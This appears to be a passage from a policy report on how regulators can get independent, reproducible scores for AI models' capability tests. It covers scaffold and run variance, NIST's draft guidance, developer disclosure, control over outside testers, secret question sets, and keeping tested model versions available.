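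Testers agree less on agents' scores. Changing only the scaffold shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Testers may also run different tasks. Because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A model that solved 334 of those 477 would score 70.0%, but its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%.

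A second team that tests an open model through a hosting provider also depends on that provider. Epoch AI found providers that returned empty or cut-off answers, and one route that did not pass the reasoning-effort setting to the model. These faults were noticeably worse for newer models, and providers tend to fix them over time. Hosting providers are therefore a poor source of independent scores in the weeks after a release, when regulators most need them.

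NAAIMES advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies. This helps catch a broken service, but a team that keeps adjusting its set-up until the scores match will also reproduce the developer's mistakes. The team should therefore record its first full result before making the comparison.

### NIST's guidance and the comment on it

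The main American guidance on such tests is a draft called AI 800-2, which NIST released on 30 January 2026. In an accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. The guidance is voluntary and is written for technical staff at companies that build, use or test AI systems.

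According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the draft asks evaluators to document, before they begin, what they intend to measure and how they will use the results. It says they should report confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims. It suggests that they consider publishing results for each question as well as averages, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

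The draft is less strict about repetition. It treats the number of attempts per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and it warns that the statistical analysis may not account for prompt format. An evaluator could apparently follow it with one prompt and few attempts, as long as the report stated the limits.

The Princeton researchers who commented on the draft want several runs to be a basic requirement. They ran 14 leading models five times on each task, for a total of more than 500 benchmark runs. They also ask evaluators to reword instructions, change data formats and deliberately cause faults such as timeouts, and to report how much the result for each task varies. They write that single runs should not be presented as establishing reliable capability.

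They aim to find out whether an agent is dependable enough to use, and some of their proposals, such as asking the agent how confident it is, matter little for a legal threshold. A model that builds a working cyberattack in one attempt out of five is undependable but may well be dangerous. Their repeated runs and reworded prompts would still provide much of what an evaluator needs to calculate a full margin of error.

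The comment also makes a good case for keeping transcripts. On tau-bench, the researchers used a model to check agents' full transcripts against rules such as charging the right amount. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which nobody could have seen from the scores. They also found that errors in the benchmark's answer key had made agents look overconfident.

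In November 2026, NIST published another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on studies that measure how much AI helps people do a task. It is open for comment until 22 February. These studies are harder to repeat than benchmarks because a second team has to recruit new participants.

### What developers disclose

Developers' reports often leave out what a second team would need to repeat a test. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on models whose parameters anyone can download. Developers reran the comparison models in a single set-up for only eight of the reports, as Mistral did for its 7B model, and copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports in 22. Only eight reports included any third-party evaluation.

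For the closed models that are more likely to reach a threshold, a regulator can't set a guard band from the intervals in OpenAI's system cards, because those intervals hold the tasks fixed. The regulator would need the number of prompts and runs, the scores from each, and the developer's estimate of the errors that the runs don't cover.

Outside testers could fill some of the gaps, but companies often control what the testers publish. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, used company documents and a survey to collect the terms of outside testing for models released in 2025.

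| Company and model | Longest access for an outside tester | Who decides what appears |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | Results from before release need approval, and OpenAI has the final say on its system card |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | Company staff write the reports and don't name the testers |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | Testers may publish after company review |
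| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not given | Testers may publish after company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not given | Testers may publish freely after release |

The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Company review can protect security or trade secrets, but it also lets a developer remove a result that would subject it to new duties. If the score determines whether a legal duty applies, the second team should send its full report directly to the regulator.

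### Paying for a second team

A second team doesn't always have to repeat everything. The table shows how far apart two teams' scores must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. It assumes that both teams test Model C, which has a run-to-run standard error of 1.8 points, with the same questions and number of runs.

| What the second team repeats | Answers it needs | Gap that chance would exceed 5% of the time |
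|---|---|---|
| 60 questions, one run | 60 | 9.3 points |
| 200 questions, one run | 200 | 5.1 points |
| 200 questions, five runs | 1,000 | 2.3 points |

A 60-question check would reveal a broken grader but not a three-point advantage from a well-chosen prompt. A regulator could require this check for every model and a full repeat of the test only for scores near the threshold. It could also pick some other models at random for the full repeat, so that developers with scores well below the threshold know theirs might be fully tested too.

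Agent tests are much more expensive to repeat. Regrading the stored transcripts costs little and checks the grader, but not the scaffold or the limits.

Google DeepMind pays its outside testers, which is reasonable because the work takes time. But a tester that hopes for another contract has a reason to please the developer, even if the payment is disclosed. The regulator could instead choose the testers and charge the developer for their work.

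### Secret questions

Evaluators can't publish questions about making chemical weapons, and they keep other questions private so that developers can't train models on them. Outsiders therefore can't check the questions or the marking. In October 2026, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a 600-question test of chemistry knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the test is meant to help government agencies judge the risk from AI models. Scale developed it with NIST's AI centre and held some of the data back.

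A trusted body can also keep the questions and run the test for everyone. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a NIST programme, launched in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers haven't seen and scores them in the same way. It starts with models that process images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The scores are comparable, but a mistake in the questions or the marking affects every score. For a test that triggers legal duties, a second body with security clearance should hold a copy and mark a sample of the answers independently.

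The evaluator can also publish a hash of the question file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. The code doesn't reveal the questions, but it changes if anyone alters them, so the second body can confirm that it has the same test.

Running a test can expose its questions, because they pass through the servers of whoever hosts the model. Epoch AI notes that a developer's own service is the natural reference for how a model should perform, but often gives weaker guarantees of data security than other providers. Evaluators with private questions may therefore avoid the most faithful version of the model. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and Google have a policy of not storing outside testers' inputs and outputs, and OpenAI offers the same on request where technically feasible. A regulator could accept only tests run without such storage.

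### Models that change or disappear

A provider can update or retire a model while its score is still in dispute. *AgentStripes* points out that anyone can check a stored result, but that the model's behaviour may be impossible to reproduce once the provider has changed the model under the same name. The scheme therefore stores the evidence along with the scores.

The second team may also have tested a different version of the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, while OpenAI gave its testers both early versions of GPT-5 and the final candidates for release. If the developer trains the model further after the outside test, a gap between the two teams' scores may reflect a real change in the model.

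With stored transcripts, a second team can regrade the answers to catch errors, look for cut-off replies and count refusals. But transcripts are poor evidence that elicitation was adequate, because they can't show what the model would have done with a better prompt or more time.

A law could require developers to keep the exact version they tested, with its settings, available to the regulator until the period for contesting the result ends. This costs little compared with training the model, and the developer doesn't have to keep selling access to it. If the developer deletes that version, the highest documented score should stand, so that developers can't avoid a retest by deleting the model.
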